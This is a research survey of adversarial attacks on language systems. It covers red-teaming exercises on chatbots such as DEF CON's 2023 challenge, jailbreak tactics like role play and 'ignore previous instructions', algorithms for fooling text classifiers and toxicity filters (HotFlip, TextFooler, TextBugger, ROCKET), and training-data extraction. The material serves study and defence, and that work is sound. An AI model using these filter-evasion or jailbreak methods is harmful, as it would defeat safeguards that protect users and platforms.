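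A pair "broke" a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. The organisers chose this rule to find the exact point where a system began to fail, which can't be found from a pair it gets entirely wrong. But the rule also made weak systems look more robust than they were. Of the six systems, the one with the lowest F1 score (0.457) broke on 26.0% of pairs, about as often as the one with the highest (0.528), which broke on 25.4%. The highest-scoring system was Strawman, which its author had intended as a naive baseline.

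Breakers earned more points for fooling accurate systems. Teams from Utrecht and Ohio State, who drew on their knowledge of grammar and meaning, scored 31.2 and 28.7. Melbourne's team, which generated its test pairs largely by machine, scored 19.3. This was an early case of people outdoing automated attackers.

One pair of sentences from the Ohio State team beat all six systems. The original review said a film was "a little too willing" to indulge itself, and the team changed this to "just willing enough". They labelled the new sentence positive, but every system classified it as negative. The sentence still described the film as bizarre and sometimes repulsive, so many human readers would also call it negative.

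The security contest used a reference program to settle such disputes, but none exists for English. Breakers supplied their own labels, and the organisers later found some of these questionable and recommended that outsiders check contested labels in future. The organisers also had trouble finding builders. A second task, on working out who did what to whom in a sentence, attracted none, and the organisers suspected that people might be reluctant to submit work for others to break.

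### Crowdworkers against a filter

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) restored the repair phase, which the linguistics contest had dropped, and repeated the whole cycle several times. They cite both earlier contests as models, but replaced the competing teams with crowdworkers and a single classifier they had trained to spot offensive comments on Wikipedia.

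The crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They could score up to five points per session, with two tries for each point. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on everything collected so far and started another round. From the second round on, a message counted only if both the original classifier and the latest one marked it as safe.

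The average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The workers also had to write subtler messages. Dinan and colleagues asked a comparison group to write offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and 18.2% of those messages contained profanity. In the third adversarial round, only 1.2% contained profanity, while 9.8% contained the word "not", compared with 2.8% in the comparison group. Hosseini and colleagues had found that negation confused Perspective, and the crowdworkers evidently discovered something similar for themselves.

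The classifier trained on three rounds of these adversarial messages reached an F1 of 67.6% on held-out adversarial messages, compared with 41.8% for the classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages from the comparison group. But its score on the original Wikipedia comments fell by about five points.

The 67.6% probably overstates the classifier's performance, because the workers had written those messages to beat earlier versions. When workers attacked the final version, the researchers also changed the rules to let them reply within a conversation, and the average score went back up to 2.89. One worker, whose partner had said that they loved to read, replied that reading the menu didn't count. No word in that reply is offensive, and the insult can only be detected from the conversation.

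### Red teaming by models and by people

Unlike a filter, which only judges what other people write, a chatbot writes its own replies, so researchers began looking for inputs that would make it write something harmful. They called this red teaming, which *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces to US military simulations of the 1960s, meant to anticipate Soviet threats. Security professionals later used the term for attacking a client's systems with permission.

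In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write test questions for another, and a classifier to flag the offensive answers. They avoided gradient searches, which tend to produce gibberish, because they wanted questions that a user might ask.

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Another copy of Gopher, prompted to continue a list of questions to ask someone, generated half a million questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. Only 2.3% of the generated questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. Many of the failures therefore came from questions that an ordinary user might ask in good faith.

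Perez and colleagues then trained the questioner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the classifier judged a reply offensive. The best version got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Because the questioner was mostly exploiting one weakness, its results show that a high attack success rate can mean a red team has found very little. The researchers also measured how varied the questions were.

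The method also depends on the classifier, which misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. Perez and colleagues found that Perspective did poorly as the classifier because it didn't take the earlier conversation into account.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to get a chatbot to say offensive or harmful things. After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end of the conversation rated the attempt from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attempts and considered about 35% successful. The researchers list the build, break and fix experiments among their influences.

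The researchers compared four kinds of chatbot, each in three sizes:

- a plain language model with one sample conversation to imitate
- the same model with fourteen samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a model that wrote sixteen replies and showed only the two least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce replies that people prefer.

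The last two used a separate scoring model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, to judge how harmful a reply was.

The paper's main finding is that RLHF models became harder to attack as their size increased, while the other models showed no such trend. This holds only when harmfulness is measured by the scoring model, and the RLHF models had been trained to score well on that same model. The workers' own ratings showed no clear effect of size. The sixteen-reply chatbot was the hardest to attack overall, though the researchers thought this was because it tended to give evasive answers.

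Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define "harmful". They had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the attempts again, and agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49. The raters lacked the knowledge to judge some attempts, since it takes an expert to tell whether instructions for making a bomb would work.

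The crowdworkers also missed some kinds of attack. About 50 of them produced 80% of the attempts, and some saved time by reusing a template that asked for insults beginning with different letters. Nobody tried to get malicious code out of the models. The researchers found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the workers' data contained no attacks of this kind.

Ganguli and colleagues published the conversations, and a Stanford leaderboard now uses some of them as a fixed test. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* lists results for 81 models on 995 items and marks the test as saturated, which generally means that scores are too close to the top to tell good models apart. This is encouraging for these particular attacks, but it is weak evidence of how well a current model would resist someone who could see its replies and try a different attack.

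### The public exercise at DEF CON

Anthropic's paper also helped to bring red teaming to the public. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that meets at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, had been planning an event where anyone could attack generative models. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the paper gave the organisers something to show people. They needed cooperation from the companies behind the models, but the companies lost interest after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the public began posting its mistakes. By the end of January the organisers had decided to cancel. Austin Carson, founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, then revived the plan. A successful trial with students in March and support from the White House persuaded the companies to cooperate.

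The event took place in August 2023. Mislove (2023), in the White House article *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public event of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of the 21 tasks as possible.

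Some of the tasks resembled security work, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to make the user an administrator of a fictional company's network. In others, participants tried to get a model to do a sum wrong, invent a law, claim to be human, or say that some groups of people are worth less than others. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, there were 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. The credit card task was the most popular, with 2,350 conversations.

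ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives success rates from the final report, including these:

| What participants tried to get | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Unequal treatment caused by overcorrecting for bias | 40% |
| A claim that one group is less valuable than another | 24% |
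| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

These figures need some caution because it is unclear what total the percentages are based on. ITPro Today reports 2,702 submissions in total, but the slides give 6,384 submissions, of which judges accepted 2,702. The figures also combine results from very different systems. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints parts of the report, explains that some companies provided research models with little safety training, while others provided systems with extra layers of protection. The data didn't show which company's model had produced each reply.

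Telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest producer of iron affected the world economy, and the chatbot described Qatar's large reserves of ore, although the country is not a significant producer.

The accounts differ on how well role play worked. ITPro Today reports that chatbots mostly resisted requests to play an evil twin or a kindly grandmother, while the summary reprinted by OODA Loop lists role play and storytelling among the successful strategies. Both could be true if companies had trained their models against these well-known scripts but not against role play in general.

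A person can ask about Qatar's iron without meaning any harm. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe. Her concern is close to Jia and Liang's interest in whether a system understands what it reads. It has little to do with a threat model, because the false answer misleads the person who asked the question.

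Judging was difficult here too. After a trial at Howard University in July, one organiser reported lacking the cultural background to grade several submissions. The recap recommends that more than one person decide the final grades.

### Who red teams, and why

By then red teaming had become an occupation for some people and a hobby for others. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed dozens of people from a wide range of backgrounds who attacked language models. They asked what the activity was, why people did it, and what strategies they used. Following grounded theory, the researchers built their explanation from the interviews instead of testing one they already had.

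They define red teaming of language models as "a limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual activity" that depends heavily on teamwork and on an "alchemist mindset". Red teamers want to find out what a model can be pushed into doing, and they don't intend to use the results to hurt anyone. The comparison with alchemy fits because they try things, keep what works, and often can't explain why it worked.

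Other accounts of motives are fairly similar. Cody Ho, the Stanford student who won at DEF CON, told Business Wire that understanding the attacks was important but that he also found it "just really fun". Michigan Public (2023) spoke to David Karnowski, a community college student who had travelled to the conference specifically for the contest. Even Ganguli's crowdworkers, who did the task for money, said in surveys that they enjoyed it.

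But the definition excludes much of what other researchers call red teaming. Perez and colleagues' method isn't manual, and most of Ganguli's crowdworkers were strangers on a website who had no team to rely on. The definition also excludes people who attack models to cause harm. Security researchers would most like to know about these people, but interviews with volunteers are unlikely to reach them.

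### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, thought the loose use of the term "red teaming" was becoming a problem for policy. Governments and companies were presenting red teaming as central to keeping AI safe. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required developers of the most advanced systems to do it and report the results. Feffer and colleagues reviewed recent exercises and the research literature, and found major questions unanswered about what red teaming involves and what role it could play in regulation.

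They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and that the term can be a useful label for many ways of reducing harm. But they object to treating it as a solution to every risk, which they say verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but don't protect much. They propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

They have a strong case that "red teaming" is loosely defined. By 2023 the term covered both a model producing half a million questions and a student trying to make a chatbot get its sums wrong. The charge of theatre is harder to apply to every exercise, because Ganguli and colleagues used their crowdworkers' choices to train safer models. But a company that says only that it has "red teamed" a product tells the public almost nothing, because the statement is true whether the testers spent an afternoon or a year on it.

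Microsoft's red team answered the sceptics from its own experience in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teams should imitate real attacks on whole products as well as testing the model inside. Their eight lessons include that breaking an AI system doesn't require computing gradients, that red teaming is different from running a safety benchmark, and that the work will never be finished. The first lesson would be familiar to anyone who had fought spam. The second helps explain how a model can do well on Ganguli's old conversations and still fail against a new attacker.

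Others wanted broader red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI red teaming concentrates on technical flaws in models and no longer draws on decades of experience in cybersecurity, where red teaming is only one tool among many. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) discusses public participation as a way to make people aware of how these systems fail and to bring in their communities' concerns. On that view, an event like DEF CON's could be worthwhile even if the companies already knew about every flaw.

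Later events addressed some of the complaints. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the second DEF CON exercise as "less flashy and more procedural" than the first. Participants had to show major flaws in a model, not just a single prompt that produced a bad answer. In late 2024 the Singapore government and Humane Intelligence, Chowdhury's organisation, ran an exercise on stereotypes in English and Asian languages. *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), from Singapore AISI, reports more than 350 participants from nine countries, which should have made it easier to find judges with the right background.

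Prizes also grew. The security company Gray Swan offered $171,800 in a contest to attack AI agents, with money from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. An automated judge decided most cases, and staff from the institute reviewed appeals.

Ganguli and colleagues ended their paper with a list of open questions, including how to define a successful red team attempt. Researchers were still working on that question in November 2026, when *What Counts as Attack Success?* appeared.

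## Word-substitution attacks and the dispute over what counts as an attack

NLP researchers who attacked text classifiers had a formal definition of success years before red teaming of chatbots became common. They adapted it from the attacks on images, whose changes were too small to see. In the text version, the attacker takes a sentence $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly and looks for an altered sentence $x'$ such that

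$$f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon, \qquad C_i(x, x') \text{ holds for every } i$$

Sim measures how similar the two sentences are in meaning, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest score allowed. Each $C_i$ is a yes-or-no condition, for example that the change adds no grammatical errors. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses the first two parts, and *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) adds the list of conditions.

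### Small changes to pixels and to words

An image file stores the brightness of each pixel as a number, usually from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to every pixel makes no visible difference. Words have no such scale. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, a difficulty that Jia and Liang had turned into a test, and a careful paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing nearly every word.

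Researchers therefore had to decide what "unnoticed" should mean for text. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks that try to preserve the text's appearance, usually by misspelling words, from attacks that try to preserve its meaning. Both are difficult because, as *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out, people and grammar checkers can easily spot invalid words and broken syntax.

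An attack may try thousands of sentences, far too many for people to check, so researchers let software estimate the similarity. The usual method relies on embeddings, which represent each word or sentence as a list of numbers. The similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means two word embeddings point in the same direction. Embeddings come from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) found that some embeddings put "better" right next to "worst", so a program looking for a synonym could pick the opposite.

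### HotFlip: using gradients to choose letters

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the white-box method that produced the capital B in "oBposition". It works as follows:

1. Represent each character as a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, all zeros except for a 1 at the letter in question. In a three-letter alphabet, "a" is (1, 0, 0) and "b" is (0, 1, 0). Changing "a" to "b" lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1.
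2. Run the classifier on the text and compute the gradient of the loss $J$ for every entry, including the zeros.
3. Estimate how much each possible change would raise the loss. For changing $a$ to $b$ at a given position, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

4. Keep several of the most promising changes, apply each one, and repeat until the classifier's answer changes or the budget runs out.

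If the gradient is 0.9 for "b" and 0.2 for "a", the method predicts that replacing "a" with "b" will raise the loss by 0.7. This is an approximation, because a gradient describes tiny changes and the entries jump between 0 and 1. But HotFlip needs only one run of the classifier and one gradient calculation to estimate the effects of all 13,800 possible single-character substitutions in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet.

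Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of the stories. Training the classifier on HotFlip's examples reduced the success rate to 69.32%. The alterations lowered human readers' median accuracy only slightly, from 87.49% to 85.71%.

The researchers then tried swapping whole words in film reviews. They required the two words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two swaps, they could produce only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one example, changing "good" to "terrific" in a negative review made the classifier call it positive. But Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledged that such cases were too rare to be much of a threat. The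 98% and 2% cannot be compared directly because they come from different classifiers and datasets, but requiring the meaning to stay the same clearly left few swaps that worked.

### TextFooler: ranking words and trying synonyms

Two years later, Jin and colleagues reported much higher success rates for word swaps. Their black-box attack, TextFooler, needs the classifier's confidence in each label but not its gradients.

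It first deletes each word in turn and measures how far the confidence in the correct label $Y$ falls. Writing $X_{\setminus w}$ for the text without the word $w$, the word's importance is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If a review scores 0.95 for "positive" and only 0.60 without the word "riveting", the importance of "riveting" is 0.35. When a deletion changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence for the new label. It then works down the ranking, skipping common function words:

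1. Find up to 50 words with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the chosen word, using embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart.
2. Remove any that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, and remove it if the similarity between the new and old text falls below the limit.
4. If any candidate changes the classifier's answer, choose the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the confidence most and move on to the next word.

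One film review described characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who were "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed these phrases to "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged from reality", and the classifier's output changed from negative to positive.

The main target was BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018 and that was among the best available for such tasks.

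| Task | BERT's accuracy before | After the attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

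The ranking made the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the one-sentence reviews but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

They also found that TextFooler could easily make real news look fake to the classifier but had much more trouble making fake news look real. Someone spreading fake news needs the second kind of error, so the overall figure overstates how useful the attack was to them.

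Human judges checked 100 altered texts from each of two tasks. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% of the time for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had only two judges, but even if the figures are accurate, some of the attacks counted as successful may have changed the correct answer.

### How changing "kid" to "girl" fools the test

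Jin and colleagues give an example of this themselves. In the first sentence, a kid with a red hat is running, and in the second, a kid is running. The classifier correctly classifies the second as following from the first. The attack then changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence only. The kid in the first sentence might be a boy, so the second sentence no longer follows, and the right answer is now "neutral".

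Suppose the classifier answers "neutral". Its answer has changed, the sentence is still grammatical, and the two words are close in meaning, so the definition counts this as a successful attack. But the classifier was right both times, and a worse one that ignored the difference between "kid" and "girl" would have passed the test.

The definition only compares two of the classifier's answers with each other. If $y(x)$ is the right answer for $x$, the attacker needs to show that $f(x') \neq y(x')$. Testing whether $f(x') \neq f(x)$ is equivalent only if the classifier was right about $x$ and $y(x') = y(x)$. Researchers rely on the similarity limit to guarantee the second condition, but a cosine between embeddings can't guarantee it.

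### TextBugger at a security conference

Li and colleagues presented TextBugger at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2019. The attack resembles TextFooler. In its black-box form, it finds the most influential sentences, ranks their words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's confidence, and tries five changes to each important word. It can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with a similar-looking character, or substitute a word with a similar meaning. It keeps whichever change lowers the classifier's confidence most.

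Li and colleagues also provided evidence that a security audience would want. They attacked commercial services from companies including Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and reported how long each attack took, because these services limit free queries and an attacker has to consider the cost. On full-length film reviews, TextBugger succeeded every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's services, taking an average of 4.61 and 23.01 seconds per review, respectively.

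It did less well against filters for toxic comments, where success rates ranged from 58.2% to 82.1%. On Perspective, the comment filter that Hosseini and colleagues had fooled with misspellings, the rate was 60.1%, and each comment took about 103 seconds. These figures are probably more useful, because people who post abuse have an obvious reason to attack such filters.

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which said they would fix the problems in their next versions. A spell-checker reduced the attack's success rate against Perspective to 35.6%. Training classifiers on altered texts reduced the success rate to between 11% and 28%, but this worked only because the defender had examples of the attack. The researchers explained that an attacker could respond by using more word substitutions, which the spell-checker rarely corrected, and by changing methods often.

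They also asked 297 crowdworkers to label original and altered texts. The workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. Jin and colleagues nevertheless criticised misspelling attacks for producing unnatural sentences, although a troll can use a visible typo as long as people still understand the insult.

### Checking what the attacks had written

Researchers soon competed to raise the success rates of text attacks. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reported beating TextFooler with a success rate above 90%, but acknowledged that some of its replacement words weren't synonyms. Morris and colleagues suspected that some of these gains came from loosening the limits on how the text could be changed. They examined the output of TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an older method that repeatedly mutates and combines altered sentences.

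A grammar checker found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors, with rates of 50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack. Some changes also destroyed the meaning. In a review that praised a film as a riveting and romantic ride, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike". People rated how far they agreed that the meaning was preserved, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack.

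Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and rejected any change that the grammar checker flagged. People now agreed, on average, that the changes kept the meaning, but the attack rarely worked.

| Task | Success with TextFooler's limits | Success with stricter limits |
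|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (two datasets) | 94.5% and 95.1% | 7.2% and 14.8% |

The success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. The grammar checker accounted for little of this. On the one-sentence reviews, removing it raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%.

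TextFooler had also seemed a better attack than GeneticAttack because its limits were looser. With the same limits for both, GeneticAttack did slightly better, at 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones, although it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

These results don't show that the classifiers were safe. Requiring a similarity of 0.98 rules out many good paraphrases, and Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would handle attacks that rewrote whole sentences while keeping their meaning.

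In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 participants a mix of original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-swapping attacks. Participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the originals as positive or negative, but only 71.86% of the altered reviews. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals.

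People's accuracy varied widely between attacks. It was 55.4% on texts from BAE and CLARE, little better than chance. On TextFooler's texts it was 85.9%, not significantly below their accuracy on the originals, though they still suspected 61.5% of the TextFooler texts.

These figures may overstate how suspicious readers would be in ordinary use. The questionnaire told participants that a program might have replaced some words, which put them on their guard. The researchers also sampled texts evenly across levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words, so the sample probably contained too many heavily altered texts, which drew more suspicion. The results still contradict the usual claim that nobody would notice the changes.

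### Why a spammer might not care about being noticed

Dyrmishi and colleagues wanted attacks that could get past human readers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already questioned whether attackers needed to do this at all. Writing mostly about defences for image classifiers, they complained that researchers were studying "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They explicitly exempted some earlier work on spam and malware. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

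- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways nobody could detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, provided that the content survives.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that looks genuine.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may submit anything that carries a particular content or payload, such as malware that still works.
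- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything at all.

One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and needs to get past software that looks for copyrighted video. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers will see that something is odd, but they won't complain because they want to watch the match for free.

Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers on security grounds should give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would face those rules. This is difficult for sentiment attacks, because it is hard to think of anyone who needs a film review that people read as negative and software classifies as positive, when someone who wants a high score can write a favourable review.

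In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) applied the argument to text. Someone posting hate speech wants to get past the filter and be understood, and doesn't care whether readers notice a stray space in an insult. Chen and colleagues also objected that most attacks need confidence scores that a real filter would not reveal, hundreds of queries to the filter, and an expert to run them. Most earlier papers had tested attacks on tasks with little bearing on security, such as sentiment analysis.

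They assembled a benchmark called Advbench, with two datasets for each of five tasks. The tasks were to detect misinformation (such as satirical or hoax news), disinformation (such as fake product reviews), toxic language, spam, and sensitive information in emails. They also wrote a simple attack called ROCKET, based partly on tricks they had seen on social media. It adds harmless words to a message, then inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters until the filter lets the message through. All the attacks had access only to the classifier's decision. The table gives success rates for one dataset per task, with the average number of queries in brackets. BERT-Attack swaps words for replacements suggested by BERT.

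| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy news | 0.4% (1,294) | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
| Computer-written product reviews | 18.2% (360) | 94.6% (401) | 97.2% (37) |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
| Spam | 0.1% (682) | 1.4% (2,955) | 6.5% (57) |
| Sensitive information | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |

TextFooler did badly partly because it had no confidence scores to rank words by. Across the ten datasets, BERT-Attack and ROCKET each had the higher success rate on five, but BERT-Attack often lost the message's meaning. Human judges rated, from 0 to 2, how well the altered toxic messages kept their abusive meaning. ROCKET averaged 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35.

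A leading defence, which looks for suspicious word substitutions and reverses them, had the same blind spot. When Chen and colleagues tested it on the offensive tweets, it restored 85% of TextFooler's successful examples but only about 13% of ROCKET's.

But ROCKET is not very realistic either. It added the word "peace" 180 times to toxic tweets that averaged about 14 words. The added words alone took up more than 1,000 characters, when Twitter's limit for ordinary users was 280. Spammers were the field's original attackers, but ROCKET almost always failed on spam, with success rates of 1.1% and 6.5% on the two datasets.

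Some attackers do need to avoid notice. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that awkward wording can give away a phishing email, and Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) treats correct grammar as essential to an attack because a grammar checker can easily catch mistakes. How much an attacker should worry about awkward or incorrect wording depends on who or what will read the message.

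### The case for keeping the limits

Even if all of this about spammers is true, researchers have a good reason to limit what an attack may change. Without limits, an attack could replace a negative review with a positive one and be counted as a success every time. Limits also make results comparable. Morris and colleagues had to hold the limits fixed to show that TextFooler's lead was an illusion.

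Limits on word substitutions also make it possible to prove that a classifier will resist an attack. If each of ten words in a sentence has five permitted synonyms, there are $6^{10}$ versions of the sentence, or about 60 million. Some defences can guarantee that none of them will change the classifier's answer. Nobody can guarantee this against everything a spammer might try. In 2026, during the dispute over defences for chatbots, researchers made a related case for well-defined problems.

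*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post, suggests that such problems are popular with researchers because they are fun, fit into one short equation and require no knowledge of the subject area.

The argument from measurement is convincing only if the limits on similarity work, and Morris and colleagues showed that TextFooler's often didn't. The argument also supports a more modest claim than many of these papers made. Limits on similarity help keep the right answer the same, which is necessary for testing whether a classifier understands language, but they are little help in judging whether a criminal could get past a filter. Chen and colleagues accept that word-swapping attacks can help researchers test, explain and improve models, but add that people improving their own model can see its internals, so they have little reason to use an attack that relies only on confidence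 scores.

The definition remained in use for a while after it was criticized. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still requires the altered text to stay within a fixed distance of the original, though it acknowledges that imperceptibility is hard to measure in language. By 2025 and 2026, attention had largely moved from attacks on classifiers to jailbreaks and prompt injection against chatbots. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can usually type anything and has no original sentence to match, which puts them in Gilmer and colleagues' unconstrained category. Language models can also now rewrite an entire message fluently, so an attacker who wants to keep the meaning no longer has to swap one word at a time.

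HotFlip's use of gradients to choose replacements reappeared in 2023 in attacks that search for tokens that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. AdvBench, the set of harmful requests released with that work, is unrelated to Chen and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.

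## Extracting training data from language models

Word-substitution attacks violate integrity because they make a classifier give the wrong answer. Around the time of TextFooler, security researchers began studying whether an attacker could also violate confidentiality by extracting the text a language model was trained on. An email autocomplete program, for example, may have been trained on millions of private messages. If one of them contained a credit card number, a stranger might be able to get the program to complete the number.

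### Why models memorise, and how to measure it

Language models can memorise passages of their training text word for word. A model's loss falls when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next, so it could do very well in training by learning the text by heart. Many researchers assumed that large models didn't do this, because they see huge amounts of text, often only once, and do almost as well on new text as on their training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) explains that this comparison is misleading because it uses averages, which can be almost the same for old and new text even when the model has memorised certain passages.

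Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, had already shown this on a small scale at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the combined text. Given the start of the sentence and the first three digits, the model completed the number. The model was much too small to store all the news, and the number did not help it predict any of that news. Training for too long did not cause the result either, since the researchers stopped when the model performed best on new text.

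To measure the effect, they planted random strings, which they called canaries, in the training data. One was a sentence giving a "random number", 281265017. After training, they worked out how probable the model considered the same sentence with every other nine-digit number, and sorted the list. If there are $N$ possible strings and the planted one has rank $r$, then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

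There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero. The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was $\log_2(10^9) - \log_2(1) \approx 29.9$ bits, the highest possible. Someone guessing blindly would need about 500 million tries on average, but only one if they could use the model's ranking. A number ranked 1,000th would have an exposure of about 19.9 bits, and one halfway down the list would have 1 bit.

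An ordinary user may not come across a secret even when its exposure is high. In this experiment, the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, although the planted number starts with 2. An attacker would have to compare the probabilities of whole numbers or already know the first few digits.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion feature for email. A phrase they planted 10,000 times among about a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10, which puts it in roughly the top thousandth of possible phrases. Rare phrases showed no sign of memorisation. But a much smaller translation model fully memorised a string after four insertions. Stopping training early didn't solve the problem. The only complete remedy they found was differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, but it made the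 models somewhat less accurate.

### Getting real text out of GPT-2

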